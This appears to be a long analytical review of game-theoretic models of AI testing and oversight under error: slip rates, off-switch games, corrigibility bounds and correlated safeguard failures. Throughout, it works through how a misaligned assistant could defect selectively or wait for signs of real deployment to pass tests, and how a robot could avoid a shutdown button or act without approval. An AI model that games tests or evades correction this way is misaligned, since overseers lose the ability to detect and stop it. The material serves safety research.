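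An AI that defects on every input fails every test, but it gets 10,000 faults whenever the company slips. If slips happen with probability *s*, this strategy has an expected value of 10,000*s*. The cautious strategy is worth about 3.7, so always defecting is better once *s* is above about 0.00037, or one in 2,700.

| Chance of releasing a failed assistant | Misaligned assistant defects on | Chance of release | Faults per misaligned assistant tested |
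|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% of inputs | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% of inputs | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | all inputs | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | all inputs | 1% | 100 |

At one slip in 1,000, average faults rise from 3.7 to 10. Almost all of the increase comes from the assistant changing its strategy, since the slips would have added only about 0.006 faults if it had stayed cautious. A safety team that estimated the harm from mistaken releases from how assistants behaved before would miss nearly all of it.

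Extra tests don't fix this, because tests restrain a misaligned assistant only if the slip rate is below about 0.37 divided by the number of tests. A company that runs 10,000 tests has to keep its slip rate below one in 27,000. With a slip rate of one in 1,000, the average number of faults stays at ten however many tests the company runs beyond about 370.

In Chen and colleagues' game, the switch does less damage at first. With *R* = 4 and 20 tests, the misaligned agent always takes the bad action once the slip rate exceeds about one in 4,600. Before the switch, it took the bad action after release about once for every 970 misaligned agents tested, so bad actions after release become more common only if the developer slips more often than that. The agent gives up its cautious strategy at such a low slip rate because that strategy often requires it to take the good action, which it dislikes.

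All these figures assume that the company is as likely to release an assistant after 1,000 failures as after one. Uploading the wrong version fits that assumption because the test results don't affect that mistake, but other errors do depend on the results. Under proper equilibrium, the company would be far less likely to release an assistant that failed every test than one that failed a single test, if it would lose more by releasing the first.

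Suppose instead that reviewers miss each failed test independently with probability 10%. An assistant that always defects then has no realistic chance of release, because the reviewers would have to miss 1,000 failures. The misaligned assistant defects slightly more often, on about one input in 900, and average faults rise from 3.7 to 4.1. A 10% error rate in reading individual tests therefore does much less harm than a 0.1% error rate in the final decision.

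The company might also notice that every piece of code is vulnerable. If it withdraws an assistant after 100 faults, always defecting is worth at most 100*s*, and the threshold rises from 0.037% to about 4%. Cautious assistants would rarely come near 100 faults, but the limit keeps them cautious.

### A mistake that reveals the test

The company can also slip when it builds the tests. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that sometimes sees a "smoking gun", evidence that can appear only in tests or only in real use. If the assistant expects to see evidence of real use often enough after release, it waits for that evidence and behaves perfectly whenever it is missing. The company then learns nothing from testing, however many tests it runs.

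With 1,000 tests, a small omission is enough to produce this effect. Suppose one real use in 1,000 contains a detail that the designers forgot to put in the tests. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, a misaligned coding assistant complies in every test, is always released, and defects only when it sees the detail. It causes ten faults on average, the same number that would result from a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing an assistant that failed its tests.

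When the misaligned agent dislikes the good action, the developer has more room for error. In Chen and colleagues' version with such evidence, enough tests still screen out the misaligned agent if the chance that the evidence reveals the real task is below 1/(*R* + 1), or 20% when *R* is 4. They also prove that enough tests screen out the agent however accurate the clues are, provided that every clue it might see has at least some fixed minimum chance of appearing in each test. A developer could try to meet this condition by planting false signs of real use in its tests.

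### Honest mistakes during testing

An aligned agent can slip too. Suppose an aligned coding assistant writes vulnerable code by mistake on 0.1% of inputs, independently each time. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so a rule that allows no failures would reject it about 63% of the time.

A misaligned assistant that defects on 0.1% of inputs passes testing 37% of the time, the same as an aligned assistant that slips at that rate. Both are equally likely to produce any given test record, so a perfect record leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%. If a deliberate vulnerability did no more harm than an accidental one, the company would have no reason to prefer either assistant. In practice, a misaligned assistant might put its faults where they do the most damage.

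The company could forgive a few failures, but a misaligned assistant that knows this will defect more.

| Failures allowed in 1,000 tests | Aligned assistant passes | Misaligned assistant defects, per 10,000 inputs | Misaligned assistant passes | Faults per misaligned assistant tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 74% | 16 | 52% | 8.4 |
| 3 | 98% | 29 | 66% | 19.4 |

Allowing three failures lets nearly every aligned assistant pass. It also raises the average number of faults from misaligned assistants about fivefold, and 40% of the assistants that pass are still misaligned.

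Chen and colleagues' game gives a better result because the misaligned agent won't take the good action more often than *R*/(*R* + 1). Suppose *R* is 4, so that this limit is 80%, and the aligned agent takes the good action 95% of the time. Under the strictest rule, a developer who keeps adding tests eventually rejects nearly every agent of either type. But the developer can instead set a pass mark between the two rates, such as 90%. As the number of tests grows, each agent's share of good actions approaches its true rate, so the aligned agent's share ends up above the mark and the misaligned agent's below it. The misaligned agent won't raise its rate to 90% to pass, because release would then be worth −0.5 to it.

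| Tests | Rule | Aligned agent passes | Misaligned agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no failures | 36% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 90% good actions | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | no failures | 0.6% | almost never |
| 100 | 90% good actions | 99% | 0.2% |

The misaligned agent's figures are based on its best reply to each rule, assuming the developer announces the rule and keeps to it. If the pass mark is above *R*/(*R* + 1), the misaligned agent stops trying to pass. If it is below, as in the example with *R* = 20, the agent behaves just well enough to pass.

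A suitable pass mark exists only if the aligned agent's error rate is below 1/(*R* + 1). If *R* is 4, the aligned agent can fail almost one test in five. If *R* is 1,000, it must fail fewer than about one in 1,000, and the developer needs good evidence that it does. A later section covers how to bound error rates. The coding assistant is the limiting case because it loses nothing by writing secure code. It will therefore meet any pass mark that an error-prone aligned assistant can meet, so the mark can limit how often it defects but can't screen it out.

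## What do models of deferring to a human say when the human or the developer errs?

In the testing models, a misaligned agent misbehaves because its aims conflict with the developer's. But an agent that shares its human overseer's aims exactly can still have a reason to avoid her checks if it expects her to make mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest model of this problem.

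### An off switch and a human who never errs

A robot has one action in mind, which has some value *U* to a human. She knows *U* but can't write down her preferences in full. The robot also wants to maximise *U*, but it has only a probability distribution over the possible values. It has three moves:

- act at once without consulting the human, for a payoff of *U*;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
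- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A human who never errs allows the action unless *U* is negative, so waiting gives the robot the good outcomes of acting without the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about *U*. If something unrelated to *U*, such as lightning, decided whether the robot switched off, the robot could never gain by waiting.

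A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the human, so it waits only if the human is sure to choose correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. A responsible car would not offer its passenger an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

### How often can the human be wrong?

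Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Acting at once is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on average. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.99(1 − *e*) − 0.01*e* = 0.99 − *e*. The robot therefore waits only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. If asking also takes some of the human's time, worth *c*, the robot waits only if *e* + *c* < 0.01.

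The limit depends on the stakes. In the next table, the action still succeeds 99 times in 100 and gains 1 when it does, but it loses more when it fails.

| Loss if the action fails | The robot waits only if the human errs less than | Otherwise the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | acts |
| 10 | 9% | acts |
| 99 | 50% | acts or switches off (equally good) |
| 1,000 | 9% | switches itself off |

The robot tolerates the most human error when acting and stopping look equally good, because that is when it most needs advice. As it becomes surer either way, it tolerates less. Even when failure would be a disaster, the robot may stop asking an error-prone human, but it then stops working instead of going ahead.

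In the first row, wrongly stopping good actions weakens the case for waiting much more than wrongly allowing bad ones. If the human wrongly stops a share *x* of good actions and wrongly allows a share *y* of bad ones, waiting is better than acting when 0.01(1 − *y*) is greater than 0.99*x*. So the robot does better to wait for a human who allows nine bad actions in ten but never stops a good one, but not for a human who catches every bad action but wrongly stops one good action in 50.

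Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that this kind of calculation works for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They replace the error-prone human with a rational one who, with some probability, wants what is good for her and otherwise wants the exact opposite. They can do this because the human has only two choices, so any mistake is the choice a rational person with the opposite preferences would make. Chance picks her preferences and the robot doesn't see the result, so standard game theory applies.

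The robot's best move depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case. Modelling her errors as randomly drawn preferences is harmless in a game with one decision. Over several rounds, it would matter whether her preferences were drawn once or redrawn each time. The robot could learn to do the reverse of what she ordered if her preferences were drawn once and stayed "opposite", but not if her errors were independent from round to round.

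### Errors that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human's errors with a logit rule, which they call noisy rationality. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where 1/β is the precision of the earlier logit model, so a larger β means more errors.

They also assume that the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is then

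σ² × (average sensitivity of her decision to *U*) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions respond to *U*, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot therefore waits only if β is below σ²/(2|μ|). Doubling the robot's confidence in the action, measured by μ, halves the noise level below which it waits.

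The next table, calculated from the same model, shows the highest error rate at which the robot still waits. It compares a human who slips at a fixed rate with one who follows the logit rule.

| Mean of the robot's belief, in standard deviations | Fixed slips | Logit errors, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The robot tolerates more logit errors than fixed slips because the human makes most logit errors when *U* is close to zero and little is at stake. A team that measured only its overseers' error rate couldn't tell which column applied. The fixed-slip column is safer to use when an overseer approves or rejects requests without reading them.

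A developer could keep the robot asking the human by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this works but makes the robot less useful. In their calculations, the average payoff is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty lowers the payoff more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the developer gets the robot's beliefs wrong

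So far the robot that ignores the human has been right to do so, given its beliefs. A developer can get those beliefs wrong.

Suppose the action is good only 60% of the time and the human errs once in 200 decisions. A robot that knew this would wait, which would give the human 0.595 on average. But the developer has mistakenly set the robot's belief that the action is good at 99.9%. The robot therefore values acting at 0.998 and waiting at 0.994, so it acts, and the human gets 0.2 on average. The human's errors alone would have lowered her payoff by 0.005. The developer's mistake alone would have done no harm, because a robot that expects a perfect human waits unless it is certain about the action. The two kinds of error together lower her payoff by about 0.4.

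*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a mistake in the robot's payoffs can do more damage. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants by watching her. In the paper's example, the human is equally likely to be either of two types. A risky action has a payoff of 2 for the first type and −50 for the second, while a safe action has a payoff of 1 for both. The robot doesn't know her type, but she can tell it which action to take.

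The developer gets a sign wrong in one robot out of ten, so that robot believes the risky action gives a human of the second type a payoff of 54. It therefore expects the action to be worth at least 2 whatever the human's type, and takes it regardless of her orders. In 5% of all cases, a faulty robot meets a human of the second type, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever orders she gives.

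A shutdown button doesn't help by itself, because the robot decides whether to obey it. Carey tries a series of repairs.

| Repair | What the faulty robot does | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown button | ignores the order | negative |
| Robot must obey the button | shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can take a route that avoids the button | takes that route | negative |
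| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | shuts down, and so does a correct robot | 0 |
| Instead, a reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on; avoiding the button loses it 0.01 | shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but avoiding the button gains it 0.01 | avoids the button | negative |

Human error explains the third row. The robot assumes that the human makes a random choice less than 1% of the time. Since it believes that the risky action is always good for her, it can interpret an order to shut down only as one of these random choices. The robot loses nothing by avoiding the button, so even a tiny chance of a mistaken press makes it do so. The last two rows show that a change of only 0.02 in the robot's payoff for avoiding the button decides whether it can be stopped.

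One reply is that Carey's robot is too sure of its payoffs. Suppose the faulty robot gave the correct payoffs a 1% probability, and the human chose at random among three options 1% of the time. These numbers imply that a single order to shut down would raise that probability to about 60%. The robot would then value carrying on at about −19, so this small doubt would be enough to make it obey.

Carey argues that the robot will doubt only if the developer builds in that uncertainty. To be safe against every mistake, the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Developers will therefore use shortcuts, which can also contain errors.

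Another reply, which Carey attributes to Milli and colleagues (2017), is to make the robot follow orders for a trial period. Afterwards it acts on its own judgement only if it predicted the orders accurately. This catches many faults, but not a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. That robot predicts every order perfectly and then keeps taking the bad action.

A defender of the approach can also say that any design fails if somebody builds it wrongly. Carey concedes that some part of the system has to work, but he would rather rely on less of it. He would rely on one shutdown module that can override the robot's actions and is small and simple enough to verify, and on the robot having no reason to damage or ignore the module and a small reason to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible within the same theory, but doesn't supply one.

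### Building deference into the payoff

The agent in Nayebi's (2025) *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* defers because its payoff rewards deferring, rather than because it is uncertain. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown.)

The payoff is a weighted sum of five parts: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The deferring part is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The weights decrease in the order listed, with gaps large enough that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. The best policy is therefore to wait whenever waiting is possible.

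The human's mistakes no longer affect whether the agent waits, so a car built this way would also wait for the toddler's permission. Nayebi notes that this holds for any error-prone human of the kind Wängberg and colleagues describe.

Waiting doesn't guarantee a good result. To show that the human benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that the human always stops an action she expects to be worse than stopping, and that stopping isn't harmful on average. Suppose one proposal in ten is worth +1, the rest are worth −1, and stopping is worth 0. If the human misjudges a proposal with probability *e*, the average result is 0.1 − *e*, so she loses on average if she errs more than 10% of the time.

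Under this design, if Carey's sign error were in the task part of the payoff, the agent would propose harmful actions but still wait for approval, and the human would have to catch them. A sign error in the deference part would make the agent avoid approval. As with Carey's module, the developer has to get a smaller part of the system exactly right.

Nayebi also allows for smaller errors, of two kinds. The payoff that the agent has learned may differ from the intended one by up to ε₁ in any situation, and the agent's plan may fall short of the best possible by up to ε₂. For a single decision, the chance that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most

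*C* × (ε₂ + 4ε₁),

where *C* is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. These measure how far the higher-priority parts of the payoff outweigh the lower ones. If each margin is 1 and both errors are 0.001, the bound is 3 × 0.005, or 1.5%. Halving the errors halves the bound. But ε₁ is the largest error in any situation, including rare ones, and training usually controls only the average error.

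The bound for many steps grows much faster. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a payoff one step later relative to the same payoff now. Over *T* steps, the bound includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1).

| Steps | Factor when γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 421 |
| 5 | 168,421 |

A violation at a late step hardly changes a discounted total, so a plan can come within ε₂ of the best total and still be very likely to go wrong at step five.

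The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed a quantity that rises with the discount factor γ. By a calculation from Nayebi's definitions, no choice of weights can satisfy this unless γ is below 1/11. The agent must therefore value the next step less than 1/11 as much as the current one, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan ahead in any ordinary sense.

With γ at 0.05 and a margin term of 3, keeping the five-step bound below 1% would require a combined error of about 0.00000002. Real agents wouldn't necessarily fail as often as the bound allows. If the one-step bound of 1.5% held at every step, regardless of earlier events, the chance of any failure in five steps would be at most 7.5%. The bound's exponential growth comes from limiting only the error in the whole plan.

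The other long-run guarantees are weaker still. Nayebi represents loss of control by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the violations above, his formula guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 within ten steps is at most 96%. His guarantee that the human benefits over many steps requires the average task payoff, even in the worst situation, to be at least the highest payoff possible in a single step. If the cap on task payoffs from the one-step game still applies, this can be true only when every step reaches the cap, and then the formula allows no error.

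### When the human knows less than the AI

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows and more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so each side may see something the other doesn't. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game and Tong's contextual-bandit game also vary what each side knows, in different ways. None of the three models includes slips.

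| Model | What only the human knows | What only the AI knows | What never goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues | her own observation | its own observation | the human's reply when the AI waits |
| Overman and Bayati | nothing | nothing | carrying out a choice to ask or to oversee |
| Tong | what she values | whether its proposal is sound | asking, and her correction when she oversees |

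In Garber and colleagues' main example, an AI helps a human delete files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI's code works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the AI knows which.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, the human can judge only by her version. She allows the code if she has version 2.0 and stops it if she has 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The AI can raise the average to 1.75 by running code for version 1.0 without asking, which loses at most 1, and waiting only when the code is for version 2.0. A perfectly rational human therefore isn't enough to make the AI always defer.

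The AI can always defer without loss if what the human sees implies everything the AI sees, and it never needs to defer in the reverse case. Between those extremes, telling the human more can make the AI defer less. In the file example, if the human doesn't know her version, always waiting is optimal and gives 0.5. Once she learns it, always waiting is no longer optimal. When she doesn't know her version, acting without her also gives 0.5, so any chance of human error would make acting better than waiting.

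Garber and colleagues assume a rational human, a single decision, free feedback and a game that everyone understands. They credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original off-switch results need free feedback. Errors are easy to add to the file example. If the human errs with probability *e* when the AI asks about code for version 2.0, waiting is worth 2.5 − 5*e* on average, so the AI should ask as long as *e* is below 1/2. If instead the AI misreads the type of code with probability *f*, its plan is worth 1.75 − 2*f*, which is still better than always waiting as long as *f* is below 3/8.

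### When both have to remember

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human can correct the agent only at a step where she has chosen to oversee and the agent asks instead of playing. Overman and Bayati prove that, when the human and agent share payoffs, there is a safe equilibrium that uses as little oversight as any safe policy can. Safe here means that the probability of ever taking an unsafe action is exactly zero.

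If either player can slip at a dangerous step that the agent can't avoid, no policy is safe in this sense, so the theorem does not apply. Slips have less effect on how the players should behave. In Overman and Bayati's test on a simulated grid with patches of lava, both players lose 50 if the agent enters lava, and 0.1 each time it asks or the human oversees. Because lava is so much worse, each player should keep doing its part even if the other often forgets. But one player's slip is enough to cause an accident. If each forgets once in 100 times, the chance of at least one failure over three dangerous steps is about 6%. If the human could step in without being asked, an accident would happen only if both slipped, and the chance would be about 0.03%. Overman and Bayati deliberately exclude such overrides to represent settings where forcing the agent to stop is too expensive or impossible.

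There is also a bad equilibrium at each dangerous step, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees. Neither gains by changing alone, because asking and overseeing only help together. Slips whose probability shrinks to zero don't remove this equilibrium, but slips at a fixed rate can. If the agent asks by mistake more than once in 500 dangerous steps, overseeing is worth the 0.1 the human gives up, and once she oversees, the agent should ask on purpose. In the experiment, the players began by intervening about half the time, which gave them many chances to learn this. Accidents fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players ended up intervening 28% of the time.

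Overman and Bayati allow for one kind of designer error, in which the two players' payoffs differ from a shared payoff by at most κ per step. If the agent then gains by playing instead of asking at one point, that change can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 4, which is 40 times the loss from one request. The result covers only changes that benefit the agent, so it doesn't limit the harm from an agent that plays by accident.

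### When a request is itself a signal

In Tong's warehouse example, the robot doesn't ask the operator about a hazardous grasp because she would let it proceed anyway. She would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%, and she puts it at 30%. Tong attributes the failure to the operator not treating a request as evidence of a hazard. If both understood that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard, she would be certain of one when it asked and would stop the grasp.

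The robot would then ask as long as it thought there was at least a 12% chance that she minds such accidents. In the example the chance is 50%, so asking would be worthwhile even if she forgot to act on the request three times in four. This robot can tolerate far more error than the 1% in the first example because it already knows that the proposal is bad and, unlike the off-switch robot, can't drop the proposal itself.

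Mistaken requests do more harm than forgotten replies, because they make requests less reliable evidence of a hazard. Suppose the robot makes the wrong choice between asking and proceeding with the same probability whether or not there is a hazard. By a calculation from Tong's payoffs, the operator still stops in response to a request as long as that probability is below 46%. But if only one grasp in 1,000 is hazardous, that probability has to be below about 1 in 500. Otherwise most requests are false alarms, and she is right to ignore them.

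Tong also considers repeated rounds in which the operator reacts to a request only from the next round on. Without slips in the model, a single request makes her certain of a lasting hazard. If a robot with a sound shelf asked once by mistake and then went ahead as usual, she would see something she had considered impossible, and Bayes' rule would give no answer. Allowing a small slip rate removes the problem. If the robot errs equally often in both directions, a request followed by an unannounced grasp is equally likely with or without a hazard, so her estimate is back at 30% until she sees how the grasp turned out.

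## How likely are errors, and do they strike each stage separately?

When only one grasp in 1,000 is hazardous, Tong's operator should listen to the robot only if it makes fewer than about one mistake in 500. A misaligned coding assistant stays cautious only if the company releases fewer than about one in 2,700 failed assistants. The error rates that matter in these models are often this small, and anyone who applies the models to a real system has to find out whether its error rate is above or below the threshold.

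### What a clean record shows

If a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no errors, the usual 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n* and lower when *p* is higher.

| Rate to rule out | Where it came up | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | the most an aligned agent may err and still be separable from a misaligned one, *R* = 4 | 14 |
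| 0.1% | the same limit, *R* = 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.037% | mistaken releases that make a misaligned assistant defect on every input | 8,100 |
| 0.01% | the agent's slip rate in most of the alarm examples | 30,000 |

A system's error rate must be well below the limit for it to pass such a test reliably. An agent that errs at half the limit completes the required trials without an error only 22% of the time, and one that errs at a tenth of the limit does so 74% of the time. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a company that saw one mistaken release would need nearly 13,000 trials to rule out a rate of 0.037%.

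For a developer's own errors, each trial is a decision about whether to release an agent that has failed its tests. A company that made one such decision a week would need more than 150 years to collect 8,100. It could get more trials by planting failed agents, though staff who suspect a drill may take more care than usual. Running the same release script 8,100 times wouldn't help much. If an engineer has set up the script wrongly, it will probably be wrong every time, so the runs are closer to one trial of the engineer than to 8,100.

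Trials of an agent are cheaper, and the bound covers deliberate departures as well as slips, provided the agent can't tell a trial from real use. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound for Kovařík and colleagues' coding assistant is 30 faults in 10,000 uses. The strategic assistant causes about ten, well below that.

### Rates borrowed from nuclear power

A company that sees too few of its own errors to estimate their rate could start from another industry's estimates. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes in particular tasks, mostly in nuclear power stations. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out its best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst splits a job into tasks, gives each a probability of error, and combines them into the probability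 that the job fails. A later method, SPAR-H, uses a basic error rate of 0.001 for carrying out an action. The US nuclear regulator has SPAR-H analysts adjust this rate for conditions that affect performance before accounting for dependence between errors.

AI companies disclosed in 2026 that they had misconfigured some of their own tests, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of the tests they configured correctly. The nuclear figure of 0.001 is therefore only a placeholder. It is nearly three times the one-in-2,700 threshold, so at that rate one person releasing assistants by hand would not be reliable enough.

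A second person could check the release, but this helps less if people are more likely to err when a colleague already has. THERP has five levels of dependence between errors, each with a percentage *a*. If the basic error rate is *k*, the probability of a second error after a first one is *k* + *a*(1 − *k*). The table uses *k* = 0.001.

| Dependence | *a* | Second person errs after the first has | Both err |
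|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| low | 5% | 5.1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| moderate | 14% | 14% | 1 in 7,000 |
| high | 50% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| complete | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The second check brings the company below one in 2,700 if dependence is moderate or less, but not if it is high. The dividing line is at about 37%.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these percentages never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors students made while starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. Dependence ranged from 20% to 100% across the eight pairs of actions they list, so every pair was above THERP's moderate level.

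These estimates are probably too high. All eight pairs failed together at least once in 12 to 16 runs, which would seldom happen if the pairs had little dependence. Yang and Park also assumed a basic error rate of 0.1%, because they couldn't measure a rate free of dependence, yet students failed the earlier action in 6% to 33% of runs. In the pair with the lowest estimate, five students failed the earlier action and one of them also failed the later one, which gives an estimate of 20%. If the students' basic error rate for the later action were 10%, the estimate would fall to 11%.

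Dependence tended to be higher when the two actions used the same part of the screen or were the same type of task. It was also higher when they involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the response to it are one task. The same student performed both actions, so errors by two colleagues may be less dependent. Still, a reviewer who repeats the first engineer's check on the same dashboard is probably a weaker safeguard than one who tests the release in another way.

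### What an agent gets wrong

An agent's errors are easier to count than an engineer's but harder to reduce to one slip rate. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a game in which AI companies race each other. In each round, a company chooses to develop safely, or unsafely but 50% faster. The leader at the end wins a prize, but may lose everything if it has often chosen the unsafe option. Before interpreting any choices, they asked one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions to see whether it could follow the game.

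| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| recall a rule | 97.4% |
| work out the final score | 53.3% |
| reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Modelling this agent with the same small slip rate at every decision would be badly wrong, because the agent fails to recall a rule about one time in 40 but fails to update the state nearly four times in five. Giving the model a verified calculation raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%. Many of its errors therefore come from arithmetic it can't do reliably, and better tools would reduce them.

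Errors in tracking the state are also unlikely to be independent across stages, because an agent that loses count in round three will probably still be wrong in round four. Small differences can likewise grow from round to round. When Pham and colleagues added a card to the prompt showing the immediate consequences of each choice, only 3.3% of paired first-round decisions changed. Most of the differences appeared later, once the histories of the races had diverged.

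The audit covered one small model, and newer ones may keep track of the game much better. Pham and colleagues compared newer models and found that the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, against 56% for people. Copies of one model often played alike. GPT-5-nano followed the same one of four broad patterns of play in 99.2% of its races, while only half of the human players followed the most common human pattern. If a developer deploys many copies of a model like this and one makes a mistake, most of the others will probably make it too.

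### A thousand errors at once

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets 0.1% of them wrong on average. Its errors may be independent, as Selten's agent normal form assumes, or they may all come from one misreading of the instructions that ruins the whole run.

| | Independent errors | All errors together |
|---|---|---|
| average number of wrong steps | 1 | 1 |
| chance of at least one wrong step | 63% | 0.1% |
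| chance of more than ten wrong steps | about 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |

The agent whose errors coincide is far safer if a single leaked file is a disaster, but the agent with independent errors is safer if the overseer can repair up to ten mistakes. The two agents also need different tests. A run of 3,000 clean steps is good evidence against independent errors at this rate, but almost no evidence against a misreading that happens in one run out of 1,000.

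Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, modelled a similar contrast. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot falls short of 120, they have a 90% chance of losing whatever they kept. A player who acts in person can make a mistake in any round, while one who delegates can do so only beforehand, by choosing the wrong ready-made agent or programming one wrongly. The agent then carries out the wrong strategy without error.

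Terrucha and colleagues let successful strategies spread through a population and measured how often groups reached the target. Choosing a ready-made agent did better than acting in person for error probabilities up to about 45%, and programming one did better up to about 16%. This may be partly because the three options differ in how many chances they give for error. At an error probability of 5%, a player who acts in person has a 40% chance of at least one slip in ten rounds, but a player who chooses a ready-made agent picks the wrong one only 5% of the time. Programming an agent gives more chances for a mistake than choosing one because it involves four settings, although some wrong settings never come into play. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment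 in which people who programmed such agents solved the dilemma accurately but not precisely.

The model is less encouraging for a developer than it looks. Each player in it configures a separate delegate, so one player's wrong choice affects one delegate in six. A developer configures one agent and releases thousands of copies, so a mistake in the configuration affects all of them.

### Safeguards that fail together

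Suppose a departure causes harm only if a test, a monitor and a human reviewer all miss it, and each misses 1% of departures. If the failures are independent, all three miss one departure in a million. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a log that records nothing, all three miss about one in 1,000. Removing the shared cause would lower that figure, but adding a fourth safeguard that depends on the same log, or perfecting each safeguard in every other respect, would not.

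Shared training is an obvious possible reason for AI safeguards to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

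Models can be expected to agree on some errors when a question has a tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other models in their set of 38. The models still agreed on wrong answers more than the estimate predicted. Tieman and Markou also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much a compression program gained from compressing their texts together. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The excess agreement fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. A developer could use this measurement to choose a monitor, but it would only reduce the problem, and the study shows an association that may not hold for every choice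 of monitor.

Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as uncertain as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that chose the better of two answers.

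| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
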